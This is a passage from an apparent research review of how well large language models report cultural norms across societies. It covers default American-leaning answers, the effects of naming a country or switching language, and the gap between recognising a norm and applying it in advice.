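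Models make smaller errors about Western societies overall, but in another exploratory analysis they don't seem to be better at describing what sets those societies apart. For each society, Eriksson and colleagues calculated how much more or less accepting it was than the average society in each scenario, then estimated how much of that difference each model reproduced, with 1 meaning all of it. The figure was 0.26 to 0.44 for Asian societies, depending on the model, and 0.18 to 0.29 for Western ones. All four models scored highest on Asia, though the margins of error were wide.

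### The same kind of model is very good at American norms

These results may seem to contradict the same research group's findings in the United States. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 scenarios that combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations. A group of 555 Americans rated the scenarios on a scale from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings for each scenario. Models predicted the average rating for each scenario. The researchers compared each model's average error with how far each person's own ratings were from the group average.

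GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, came closer to the average than all 555 people. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each came closer than at least 98% of them. The models' average errors ranged from 0.68 to 0.87 points. People could answer only in whole numbers, but even with their estimates rounded the same way, the models each came closer than at least 96% of the people.

The models also had an easier task because they predicted an average, while the people gave their own opinions. An American who thinks it is fine to dance in a lift may still correctly predict that most Americans would disapprove. Strimling and colleagues argue that people who rate appropriateness are reporting a standard they believe others share, not a personal taste, but they accept that a better comparison would have people predict the average too. Until someone makes that comparison, the result shows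 that a model is a better guide to the average American's judgment than one American's opinion is, not that models understand American norms better than Americans do.

Some of the models' errors were large. Americans rated reading in church 6.43 on average, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.73. Strimling and colleagues think the respondents had hymns and scripture in mind, while the model treated reading as a private activity that would be rude during a service. GPT-4.5 also predicted 7.41 for kissing at the cinema, which Americans rated 4.57. Films and novels may make it seem more welcome than it is to other moviegoers.

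A model can report American norms accurately but be inaccurate about how norms differ between cultures, because the two tests measure different things. In this invented example, a model gives the same answers for two societies.

| Scenario | Society X | Society Y | The model's answer for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in a park | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Laughing on a bus | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Cursing at a funeral | −2.3 | −1.9 | −2.1 |

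The model's answers are never off by more than 0.2 points, and they correlate with the ratings in each society at above 0.99. Anyone who tested it in only one of the two societies would conclude that it reports the norms there very accurately. But its answers contain no information about how the two societies differ, such as that people in X object more to laughing on a bus.

Real models are similar, though not quite this bad. In the comparison with GSEN, their within-society correlations were between 0.83 and 0.87, because they correctly identified which scenarios most people object to. But their estimates for the same scenario in different societies had a standard deviation of only 0.25 to 0.29 points on a scale five points long.

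Eriksson and colleagues also compared the models with individual people in all 90 societies. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 was closer to a society's average than 82% of that society's respondents were. The figure was 58% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55% for GPT-5 and 46% for GPT-5.4. Results for single societies ranged from 2% to 99%, so the American result doesn't hold in every country. GPT-5.4 probably did worst because it rated scenarios 0.64 points too low on average, which lowers its score in this comparison but doesn't affect its compression or correlations.

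### Earlier tests on contested moral topics

Before GSEN, researchers had compared models with surveys, but on issues such as abortion and divorce. *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023) used 19 topics from the World Values Survey in 55 countries and eight from a Pew Research Center survey in 40. Both surveys measure personal normative beliefs, meaning what respondents themselves find justifiable or morally acceptable.

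Their main test did not ask the model a question. It compared how likely the model thought two endings of one sentence were, such as "In [country] getting a divorce is always justifiable" and "... never justifiable":

score = log [p(positive ending) / p(negative ending)].

A score above 0 means the model favours the positive ending. Ramezani and Xu averaged the scores over five pairs of endings, including "right" and "wrong", so the result would not depend on one choice of words.

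GPT-3's scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the World Values Survey and 0.50 with the Pew survey. When Ramezani and Xu gave GPT-3 multiple-choice questions instead, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.66. Without country names, GPT-3's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with English speakers' ratings of mostly uncontroversial statements, such as that you should not kill people. Ramezani and Xu concluded that GPT-3 had some knowledge of moral norms in different countries, but much less than it had of English speakers' norms.

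These correlations are higher than the 0.23 to 0.33 for newer models on everyday norms, but the two sets measure different things. Ramezani and Xu put all combinations of topic and country into one calculation. People in most countries condemn violence more than divorce, so a model that gave the same answers for every country could still get a positive correlation by ranking the topics correctly. Eriksson and colleagues removed this advantage by calculating a separate correlation for each scenario.

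GPT-3's errors also depended on the region. For countries outside the rich West, it rated abortion, casual sex, political violence and wife-beating as more acceptable than people there did. For rich Western countries, it rated homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage as less acceptable than people there did. Something similar may hold for newer models. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others. On issues where Western countries tend to be more permissive, such as abortion and casual sex, errors in these directions make countries look more alike. The error about wife-beating is more likely to make non-Western countries look worse than they are.

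*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared the spread of models' moral scores with the spread in surveys and also found compression. So the pattern isn't limited to GSEN or to ordinary behaviour such as eating on a bus.

It is harder to judge whether models have improved on these topics, because the sentence-ending method gives erratic results. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) applied it to many more models. On the World Values Survey, the correlation was 0.44 for Google's Gemma model with 9 billion parameters (numbers set during training), but 0.04 for a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion and −0.33 for a version of Llama 2 of the same size. A model with no information about the countries would score about 0, so a clearly negative correlation suggests that the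 method was measuring something else.

GPT-4o did substantially better. But OpenAI's service does not provide the probabilities the method needs, so Mohammadi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each behaviour from −1 to 1 instead. The improvement could come from the model or from the more direct question.

### Is GSEN a fair test?

The main objection to the recent results is that GSEN's participants don't represent their societies. Local researchers recruited them by email, on social media and through survey companies. Their average age was 27. Students made up 55% of them and non-students 23.5%, with no information about the rest. A model might describe Kenyans accurately and still score lower because the survey had mostly reached Kenyan students.

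Eriksson and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-5 to estimate the ratings of university students, and compared its answers with those of students in 54 societies. The estimates changed considerably but hardly improved. The average cross-cultural correlation was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the general prompt. If the mismatch between students and everyone else were the main problem, the correlation should have risen much more, unless GPT-5 is even worse at estimating students' ratings than those of the general population.

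They also found that averages for students alone and for the full sample were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98 across societies. But students make up most of the full sample, so this mostly compares students with themselves. Comparing students with non-students would be a stronger test. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues made this comparison for moral priorities, such as whether it is worse to hurt someone or to be disloyal to one's family, and found almost no difference. They did not make it for the 150 scenarios, however, and non-students who answer a university's survey may resemble students anyway.

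Across about 70 societies, GSEN agreed well with nationally representative surveys on belief in God (a correlation of 0.85), gender equality (0.74), and the acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce (0.73). This suggests that GSEN's samples capture some real differences between countries. But these are broad values and contested moral issues, and a sample could reflect a country's religiosity accurately while misrepresenting its norms about eating in a library. The comparison included no representative survey of everyday norms, so it can't show whether GSEN is accurate on behaviours such as talking, where the models did worst.

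Unrepresentative samples could bias the results in either direction. Students in different countries may be more alike than older people in those countries are. If so, GSEN understates the differences between societies, and the models' true compression figure is even lower than 0.43 to 0.49. But a survey company in one country and a psychology class in another will reach different kinds of people, which adds differences unrelated to culture. This would make the models look more compressed and more weakly correlated than they are. Correcting for noise by splitting each sample in half doesn't remove this problem, because both halves come from the same recruits.

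None of this makes it likely that the models are accurate and the survey wrong. A model that described general populations well should have scored above 0.07 on talking, unless GSEN's ratings of talking contain almost no real cultural differences. But a representative sample might change the exact figures noticeably.

### Missing knowledge or a poor question?

The study can't show whether the models lacked knowledge, were prompted poorly, or had difficulty turning what they knew into a number. Eriksson and colleagues did rule out some simple faults in the prompt. On 30 of the scenarios, they asked directly how appropriate the behaviour was in the named society, without mentioning survey respondents. They also replaced the original scale with one from 0 to 100. Compression stayed between 0.41 and 0.55, and the average correlation between 0.22 and 0.33. The main prompt had accidentally left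 out a space before the scenario, but restoring it made no real difference. Prompting in local languages helped modestly, so English prompts had not brought out everything the models could report.

Reasoning may also matter. The two models with the highest cross-cultural correlations, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, typically wrote about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) of hidden reasoning per answer, although the researchers had set Gemini's reasoning allowance to its minimum. GPT-5.4 wrote none, and Claude Opus 4.6 ran with its extended thinking switched off. With only four models from three companies, the pattern could easily be a coincidence. Running one model with and without reasoning would be a simple test.

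Each prompt also named only one society. A person rating laughing on a bus in Finland might think mainly about buses, and would think harder about Finland if also asked about Brazil. Asking the model to rank twenty societies on one scenario would direct it to the differences. If the rankings were much more accurate than those implied by the separate estimates, the model had knowledge it didn't use when answering the original prompts. If they were no better even with long reasoning, missing knowledge would become the more likely explanation.

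Newer models have replaced all four and may do better, but the existing results show no clear trend. GPT-5.4 had a slightly lower correlation and lower compression than GPT-5, but it also answered without reasoning. In the American study, GPT-5 ranked the scenarios better than GPT-4.5 but had a larger average error. A newer model's reports about a society therefore need their own comparison with people's ratings, preferably across several societies and including behaviors besides kissing.

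## Whose norms appear by default, and what changes when a country is named or the language is switched?

Someone who asks a chatbot whether it is rude to arrive late may not say which country they live in. The reply then depends on the model's default profile, the set of norm judgments it gives when no country is named. Researchers have compared default profiles with the model's answers for named countries and with the answers of people who live there. The claim that a model is "American by default" can rest on either comparison, and the two sometimes give different results.

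### The default matches the model's own picture of the United States

Eriksson and colleagues had their four models rate the 150 GSEN scenarios again without naming a society. They then measured the average distance between each model's default ratings and its own ratings for each of the 90 named societies. For GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest society was the United States, at a distance of 0.11 to 0.20 points on the scale from −2.5 to +2.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, Australia was closest at 0.16 points, and the United States was nearly as close at 0.17. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest.

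This doesn't seem to be simply because the models' American profiles were average, which would have put even a vague answer near them. The average of all 90 profiles was further from each model's default than its closest society was. The United States also ranked only between 40th and 81st when societies were ordered by how close they were to the average of the others.

The default profiles were not especially close to the judgments of real Americans. When Eriksson and colleagues ranked the 90 societies by how close their survey results were to each default, the United States came between 4th and 24th. A default can be close to a model's American profile but not to real Americans' judgments because the models' estimates contain large errors. Their estimates for a named society differed from its survey averages by 0.68 to 0.93 points on average, several times the distance between a model's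 default and its American profile.

Some of the gap may come from the models' generally harsher ratings. All four models rated scenarios lower than people did, which would bring their default ratings closer to the survey results of stricter societies. Repeating the ranking with this harshness removed would show whether the default ratings are closer to American ones in their pattern across scenarios than in their overall level.

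Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4o with norms from their study of film plots. They had it rate the accuracy of 20 norms from each of the four countries on a scale from 1 to 5. Some prompts named one of the countries and others named none. GPT-4o rated each norm 30 times per prompt, which gave the researchers a distribution of ratings.

They compared the distributions with Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure that Chae and colleagues used for caricature and flattening. If *P* and *Q* are the shares of answers at each rating under two prompts, and *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, then

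JSD = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*),

where Σ means adding up over the five ratings. Suppose that GPT-4o rates a norm 5 in 90% of its default answers and 4 in the rest. If naming a country lowers the share of 5s to 50%, the divergence is about 0.15. If it lowers the share to 25%, the divergence is about 0.34.

Naming the United States changed GPT-4o's ratings least, with an average divergence from the default of 0.12, compared with 0.20 for Iran, 0.24 for India and 0.33 for China. These figures are a weaker measure of how far apart the ratings were, because the formula ignores the order of the scale and counts a shift from 5 to 4 as much as a shift from 5 to 1.

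Both studies compare a model's default answers with its own answers about a country, so errors in the latter can produce a large gap by themselves. For example, GPT-4o wrongly predicted Chinese views of overwork, and its prediction was further from its default answer than the Chinese raters' actual answers were. The next section covers research that looks for a US default in a model's internal activations.

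### Comparing the default with people's answers

To find out whose judgments a model's default answers resemble, researchers need to compare them with people's answers. Most such studies have used surveys about values, so their results don't transfer directly to norms about behavior such as talking on a bus.

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) criticised describing a model's performance as "human" without specifying which humans, and concluded that the models of the time most resembled people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. For *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues gave five of OpenAI's GPT models ten questions from the World Values Survey. When the prompt described the respondent only as an average human being, all five models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking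 countries and Protestant Europe. Naming the country where the respondent was born and lived was more effective at matching that country's answers with the newer models, but it made the match worse for some countries.

In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested eight later models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They used a 24-question survey by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, with questions such as how important job security is and how often people feel nervous. Fixed formulas turn the average answers into scores on six dimensions, such as individualism. They collected 50 answers per question for each prompt, then measured a model's distance from a country by adding up the differences between the model's six scores and the country's published ones. A distance of 60 therefore means an average difference of 10 points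 per dimension.

With no country named, five of the eight models were closest to the United States out of the six countries compared (China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States). Their distances from the United States ranged from 52 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 114 for Claude Opus 4. Both DeepSeek models were further from China than from any of the other five countries, so a developer's home country does not determine the default.

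Llama 3.1 and GPT-4, however, were closest to Iran. The scoring offers a simpler explanation than two American models having absorbed Iranian values. Hofstede's formulas include a constant, chosen by the researcher, that moves all scores on a dimension up or down. Luther and Brown set each constant so that the highest and lowest scores in their study averaged 50. Iran's published scores are within ten points of 50 on five of the six dimensions, so a model that gives middling answers will end up near Iran whatever its values.

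The same choice affects the American result, because adding or removing one unusual model could shift everyone's scores and change which country is closest. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, chose not to compare absolute scores on this survey because nobody has reported the constants behind the published country scores.

The choice of countries also affects the result. The United States was the only English-speaking country among the six, and France the only other Western one, so a model closest to Canada or the Netherlands would probably have counted as American. Using 11 countries, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that ten models leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance.

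Together with Tao and colleagues' results, this is stronger evidence for a default that leans towards rich, mostly Western countries than for a specifically American one. The evidence for an American default is stronger when the countries being compared share a language. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared nine models' English answers with the World Values Survey. All nine matched people in the United States better than people in other English-speaking countries, such as Kenya and the United Kingdom.

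The source of the lean is uncertain. The mostly English training text and the developers' tuning could both contribute. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, points out that Anthropic aligns Claude with written principles, which may carry the cultural perspective of the people who wrote them. But Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found very similar patterns in American, European and Chinese models, which overlapping training text could explain but one company's principles can't.

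### What changes when a prompt names a country

Luther and Brown also gave each model the survey with a prompt that described the model as an average person from one of the six countries. Naming Japan reduced DeepSeek V3.1's distance from Japan's published scores from 252 to 98. GPT-5's distance barely changed, from 255 to 253, but its individual scores show that it did not ignore the instruction.

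| Dimension | Japan, published | DeepSeek V3.1, no country | DeepSeek V3.1, Japan | GPT-5, no country | GPT-5, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 54 | 40 | 47 | 14 | 84 |
| Individualism | 46 | 104 | 49 | 78 | −4 |
| Masculinity | 95 | 43 | 70 | 68 | 22 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 92 | 44 | 85 | 30 | 81 |
| Long-term orientation | 88 | 39 | 56 | 37 | 52 |
| Indulgence | 42 | 73 | 17 | 84 | −11 |

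GPT-5's scores moved by 359 points in total, compared with 203 for DeepSeek V3.1. GPT-5's scores went far past Japan's on individualism, indulgence and power distance, which measures how readily people accept unequal power. On masculinity, Hofstede's name for an emphasis on achievement and success, GPT-5 moved away from Japan's score.

GPT-5 also gave all four Asian countries similar scores on three dimensions: power distance (84 to 101), individualism (−4 to 13) and indulgence (−12 to 1). It seems to have relied more on a general idea of a hierarchical, collectivist and restrained society than on anything specific to Japan. This is caricature in Chae and colleagues' sense, because the model's answers for Japan and the United States differ far more than the published scores do. The constants don't affect how far GPT-5's scores moved, but they do affect how close they ended up to Japan's published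 scores.

Naming the United States moved GPT-5's scores by only 28 points in total. Naming it also changed the answers little in the studies by Eriksson and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, although those studies measured judgments of norms and this survey measures values.

Rich Western countries can be hard to imitate too. When the prompt named France, all eight models were closer to the United States than to France, and their combined distance from France rose from 1,310 to 1,489. Across the six countries, naming the country reduced the total distance for seven of the eight models and increased it for Llama 3.1. A developer who adds a user's country to the prompt can therefore expect different answers, but has to check for each country whether they are better.

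### Naming a country or switching the language

A user in Cairo might not mention Egypt but might well write in Arabic, and a model could use the language as a cue. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn tested how much such a cue helps compared with an explicit instruction. They gave ten models 63 questions from Hofstede's survey and the World Values Survey in 11 languages, pairing each language with one country. Native speakers checked the translations.

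One version of the prompt was in the local language and asked for the perspective of "a human". Another was also in the local language but asked for the perspective of, say, a Turkish person. A third was in English and asked for the Turkish perspective.

They also tried prompts that didn't specify a perspective, but left these out of the main analysis because the models switched between answering as people and as machines. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time as very important and sometimes as not at all important, on the grounds that an AI doesn't need any. A default profile from such prompts may reflect a model's descriptions of itself more than any culture.

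Switching the language and naming a perspective both changed the answers, but naming a perspective brought them closer to the country's survey results. Doing both worked no better than naming the perspective in English, and the answers still leaned towards the same four countries in every version. Naming a perspective also produced some crude stereotypes. Asked to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, Gemini 1.5 Pro described leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields. Llama 3.1 began several of its Russian answers with "Comrade".

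The models in this study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 or earlier, but its conclusion about language agrees with earlier work on Egypt. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues, 2024) compared four models' answers with survey data from Egypt and the United States. All four matched the American answers better, and prompting in Arabic did not consistently bring them closer to the Egyptian ones.

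Rystrøm and colleagues got more encouraging results for some languages. Their prompts named no country and asked the model to imagine how several random people would answer a question about, for example, same-sex marriage. They compared the answers with American values and with the values of countries where the prompt's language is spoken. All nine models were closer to American values in Portuguese, but only one was in Danish and none were in Dutch. The researchers suggest that Danish text gives a model a more consistent picture than Portuguese text does because most of it comes from a single country.

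But the Danish and Dutch results might have little to do with language. Tao and colleagues found that models' default values were already close to those of Protestant Europe, and Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that models leaned towards the Netherlands. A model could give much the same answers in Danish as in English and still match Danes better than Americans. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that a model's answers match Danish values better when it is asked in Danish than when it is asked in English. The same test would be more informative in Vietnamese or Swahili, because the models' defaults are probably further from the values of people who speak those languages.

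### Local languages and everyday norms

Eriksson and colleagues directly tested how language affects the norms that models report. They asked the four models about 16 societies and 30 scenarios, in English and in the language of each society's GSEN questionnaire. Both versions of the prompt included the society's name. The table gives each model's cross-cultural correlation and compression.

| Model | Correlation, English | Correlation, local language | Compression, English | Compression, local language |
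|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

Every model improved on both measures, but the correlations stayed low. The spread of Claude Opus 4.6's estimates across societies doubled, yet the model became only slightly better at identifying which societies were more accepting.

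The languages themselves may have caused some of the extra spread. If a model tends to give higher ratings in Turkish than in German, its estimates for Turkey and Germany will differ even if it has no information about either country. Eriksson and colleagues therefore asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. When all the prompts were in Turkish, Claude Opus 4.6 gave estimates for the four societies, including Brazil and China, that were much further apart than in English, with a compression of 0.74 instead of 0.41. But these estimates reproduced a smaller share of the differences in the survey, 24% instead of 40%.

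GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced more of the surveyed differences between societies when prompted in each society's own language than when prompted in English. GPT-5 reproduced less, and Claude Opus 4.6 about the same. Neither gain was larger than its standard error, so both could easily be due to chance.

People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation can't explain the differences between their answers. The researchers calculated how much of the surveyed difference each model reproduced, where 1 would be all of it and 0 none. The four models scored between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic. None of them reproduced the difference to any useful degree, and switching to Arabic didn't help.

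### Why a native language need not give a native view

Tonga and colleagues expected GPT-4o to describe a culture most authentically in that culture's own language. So for their Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph, they generated the statements about China, Egypt, Japan and Indonesia in both English and the local language, and had native speakers judge samples of each. The paper calls specificity to the country "cultural relevance".

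| Country and language | Specific to the country | Correct | Chain makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, English | 56.9% | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Egypt, Arabic | 13.4% | 82.8% | 89.9% |
| China, English | 80.8% | 86.9% | 70.2% |
| China, Chinese | 59.1% | 85.2% | 59.9% |
| Japan, English | 72.7% | 88.3% | 42.9% |
| Japan, Japanese | 55.9% | 83.4% | 63.9% |
| Indonesia, English | 40.0% | 81.0% | 72.2% |
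| Indonesia, Indonesian | 42.1% | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| England, English | 40.0% | 96.6% | 82.9% |

The raters judged 13.4% of the Arabic statements to be specific to Egypt, compared with 56.9% of the English ones. Tonga and colleagues conclude that models express cultural knowledge better in English, probably because they have learned from less text in other languages.

But a low score for specificity is not necessarily a failure, because an account of daily life written for locals may contain a lot that is also true elsewhere. English texts about Egypt are often written for foreigners, so they dwell on what foreigners would find different. Egyptians writing in Arabic for other Egyptians have no reason to do that, and most of what they write about breakfast or visiting relatives would seem ordinary to them. England's score supports this reading, since the statements about England were also in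 the local language and most of them were not specific to England.

Arabic is also a special case because the statements were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language that Arab countries share. Text in that language describes life in all of those countries, and a custom that Egyptians share with Jordanians and Moroccans is not specific to Egypt. Indonesian is used mainly in one country, and the statements in Indonesian did not become less specific. But Japanese is also used mainly in one country, and the score for Japan fell by 17 points, so sharing a language can be only part of the explanation.

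Neither point explains why correctness was lower in the local language for all four countries, by 10 points in Indonesia's case. A shortage of training text is the more likely cause. GPT-4o's Arabic statements may have been both more like an insider's account and less reliable.

The statements' usefulness to other models slightly supports the insider reading. In Tonga and colleagues' tests on small models, average accuracy was higher with added local-language material than with added English material in every comparison, but only by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. A better test would be to translate the Arabic statements into English and the English ones into Arabic, then have the same Egyptians rate them all without knowing which were the originals. That would separate the content of GPT-4o's statements about Egypt from how well it wrote in each language.

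A model may also answer an Arabic question with knowledge it learned mainly in English. Kharchenko and colleagues (2024), cited by Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, suggest that models store much of their knowledge of other cultures in English, and therefore from an outsider's perspective. If that is right, an answer in fluent Arabic can still describe Egypt as a foreigner would.

Translation can change the question as well. In the English version of the World Values Survey, respondents rate how justifiable casual sex is. The German version refers to sex with frequently changing partners, and the Arabic version to sex outside marriage. People in each country answered these same versions, so a model's Arabic answers can be compared with Egyptians' answers. But if a model rates casual sex as less justifiable in Arabic than in German, the difference may just reflect the wording.

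Finally, language affects a model's manner. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) covers 309,815 conversations in 20 languages. After adjusting for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, the researchers found that Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and leaned most towards accuracy and correction in English and Russian. Anthropic does not yet know why, and the study did not test which norms Claude reports. Still, these differences make it harder to infer norms from the advice Claude gives. If Claude is gentler about a late guest in Hindi than in English, it may be applying a different norm about lateness, or it may just be gentler in Hindi.

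## Does a model that can report a norm also apply it?

Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a dinner invitation rarely asks about local norms. To give good advice, the model has to use the relevant norm without being asked. An earlier test gave models the easier task of judging other people's behaviour by a country's norms.

### Judging behaviour in 75 countries

*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) gave models 2,633 short situations from 75 countries and asked whether a character's behaviour was acceptable, unacceptable or neutral. In one, Michael empties his plate at a dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The correct answer for Egypt is "unacceptable", because guests there should leave a little food. The situation gives no hint of the country. The researchers added either the country alone, the country with a related value, or the norm itself.

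The norms came from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide that several Australian organisations launched to teach Australians about other cultures. Community experts, religious leaders and academics check its content, which draws on interviews with people from each community. Rao and colleagues note that the Atlas covers only the dominant culture of each country.

Given only the country, the best models were right 51% to 56% of the time. Adding the value raised this to between 59% and 63%. With the norm in the prompt, Mistral-7B scored 81.8% and GPT-4 scored 87.6%, though GPT-4 may have been helped by having generated the situations. People scored 95.6% with the norm and 91.6% with the country and value, but the second figure comes from only 36 situations.

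The "neutral" situations account for some of the models' errors. The researchers built them from another region's norms, so that the behaviour neither followed nor broke the norm being tested. In a Mexican example, Alex shares his lunch with a friend who turns up unexpectedly, and the norm is about complimenting the food. Even with the norm in the prompt, five of the best models averaged 42% on neutral situations, compared with 98% for people. But if the prompt names only the country, a model could reasonably answer that sharing lunch is acceptable, and this would count as an error.

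The test is still hard without the neutral situations. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025), GPT-5 scored 59.2% on the remaining situations when it wasn't given the country and 53.7% when it was, while guessing would score about 50%. Much smaller models have since done far better at choosing between two behaviours based on the same guide, so the form of the question may partly explain GPT-5's low scores.

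### Choosing a behaviour and advising it

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) compares choosing with advising. Its benchmark, CultureLens, has 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries, which the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote from the Cultural Atlas. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the host must decide what to do with it. According to the Cultural Atlas, Indonesians don't open gifts immediately.

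In one version of the task, the model chooses between setting the gift aside and opening it right away. In the other, it writes advice in its own words, and two other language models judge whether the advice matches the guide. The researchers tested three open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Qwen 3.5 (27 billion), under eight conditions. The table gives the lowest and highest of the three models' scores.

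| Added to the prompt | Chose the documented behaviour | Advised it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.9–77.8% | 40.4–51.9% |
| Country | 75.6–87.3% | 58.2–74.5% |
| Value | 81.6–94.1% | 60.8–75.1% |
| True norm | 85.6–97.8% | 76.0–82.4% |
| Country and value | 85.4–95.5% | 75.9–88.8% |
| Country and true norm | 93.4–98.3% | 92.6–95.5% |
| Country, value and true norm | 94.7–99.5% | 91.8–98.1% |
| Country and false norm | 29.1–44.0% | 16.2–42.9% |

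The conditions that include a value cover only the 3,495 scenarios that had one. For example, the value for a scenario about giving feedback in Thailand was that avoiding harm or offence to others is important.

When only the country was named, all three models chose the documented behaviour in multiple-choice tests more often than they advised it. Arif and colleagues conclude that models often recognise the right behaviour without producing it, so these tests overstate how well the models would advise a user.

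Lucky guesses could explain much of this gap, however. Suppose that a model knows the answer in a share *k* of scenarios and picks at random in the rest. Then

share chosen correctly = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2.

For Llama, Gemma and Qwen, *k* is 51%, 67% and 75%, close to the 58%, 63% and 75% of scenarios in which they gave the documented advice. Models don't really pick at random, but the calculation shows that a two-option test will produce a gap even if a model applies everything it knows.

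The judges were also stricter than people. Three annotators labelled a sample of replies and accepted 59% of them, while the judges accepted about 49%. The annotators agreed with each judge about 86% of the time. They also rated 200 of the scenarios for faithfulness to the guide, giving an average of 4.79 out of 5, but this doesn't show that the guide is right about Indonesia.

Many of the replies that fell short were incomplete rather than wrong. Arif and colleagues read 60 replies that the judges had marked as partly matching the guide. In 36, the advice suited the country but left out the behaviour the guide documents. When asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths, museums and walks but not time with family, which the guide emphasises.

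### Other evidence of a gap

In some other studies, guessing can't explain the difference between multiple-choice and open-ended results. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini chose the correct option for 87.0% of multiple-choice questions about Igbo culture but gave a fully correct explanation in only 2.3% of its open answers. Part of that drop, though, is because giving a full explanation is much harder than choosing the correct option.

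He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, tested language models on taboos from 77 countries and territories. Some questions were direct, such as whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat, which in China implies that his wife is unfaithful. Others hid the taboo in an apparently harmless request. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 70.9% of the direct questions correctly but gave an offensive reply to 87.0% of the hidden ones, so the problem isn't limited to small models. Random guessing would answer half of the direct questions correctly, so 70.9% may overstate how many of the taboos the model could recognize.

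*AdaCultureSafe* (2026) found almost no correlation between models' knowledge of a culture and how respectful their answers were. This is consistent with a gap between reporting a norm and applying it, but it could also mean that respectful wording depends mostly on a model's general manner.

The clearest evidence concerns units of measurement. These are conventions rather than social norms, but each country has one correct answer. For *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) wrote conversations in which the user gives clues to their nationality, such as buying a thermometer from the French shop Fnac, and then asks about a picture, such as what temperature it shows. With two clues, models identified the country almost perfectly but used its units much less reliably. When prompted to work out the user's background before answering, the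 best models used the right units about as often as they identified the country.

*Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models translated culturally specific expressions better when they explained them first. NORMCRAFT, described earlier, improved replies by writing down the relevant norms before answering. These results suggest that models often have knowledge they don't use. But writing a norm into the prompt helps only if the norm is accurate.

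### A default inside the model

CultureLens also adds evidence about default profiles, which earlier research had measured from outputs. When the prompt named no country, the three models' advice matched the guide 22 to 26 percentage points more often for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States than for other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to 7 to 9 points. Arif and colleagues read 45 of the replies that conflicted with the guide and found that they mostly recommended direct, punctual and egalitarian professional manners.

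Some of this gap may come from the guide, which was written for Australians and so probably focuses on customs that differ from Australian ones. Typical English-language advice would then conflict with its entry on Indonesia more often than with its entry on Canada.

The researchers therefore also looked inside the models. A language model processes a prompt in layers, and at each layer it represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called its internal state. Arif and colleagues took the state at the point just before the answer begins, and measured how far naming the country moved it:

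shift = |state with country − state without country| / |state without country|,

where the vertical bars mean length, as in the formula for cosine similarity.

In all three models, naming the United States shifted the model's state less than naming any of the other 74 countries. The shift was 52%, 54% and 73% of the average for countries outside the five English-speaking ones. Canada and the United Kingdom also had small shifts, but New Zealand's was only the 31st smallest in Gemma. Countries with larger shifts tended to gain more from being named, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65.

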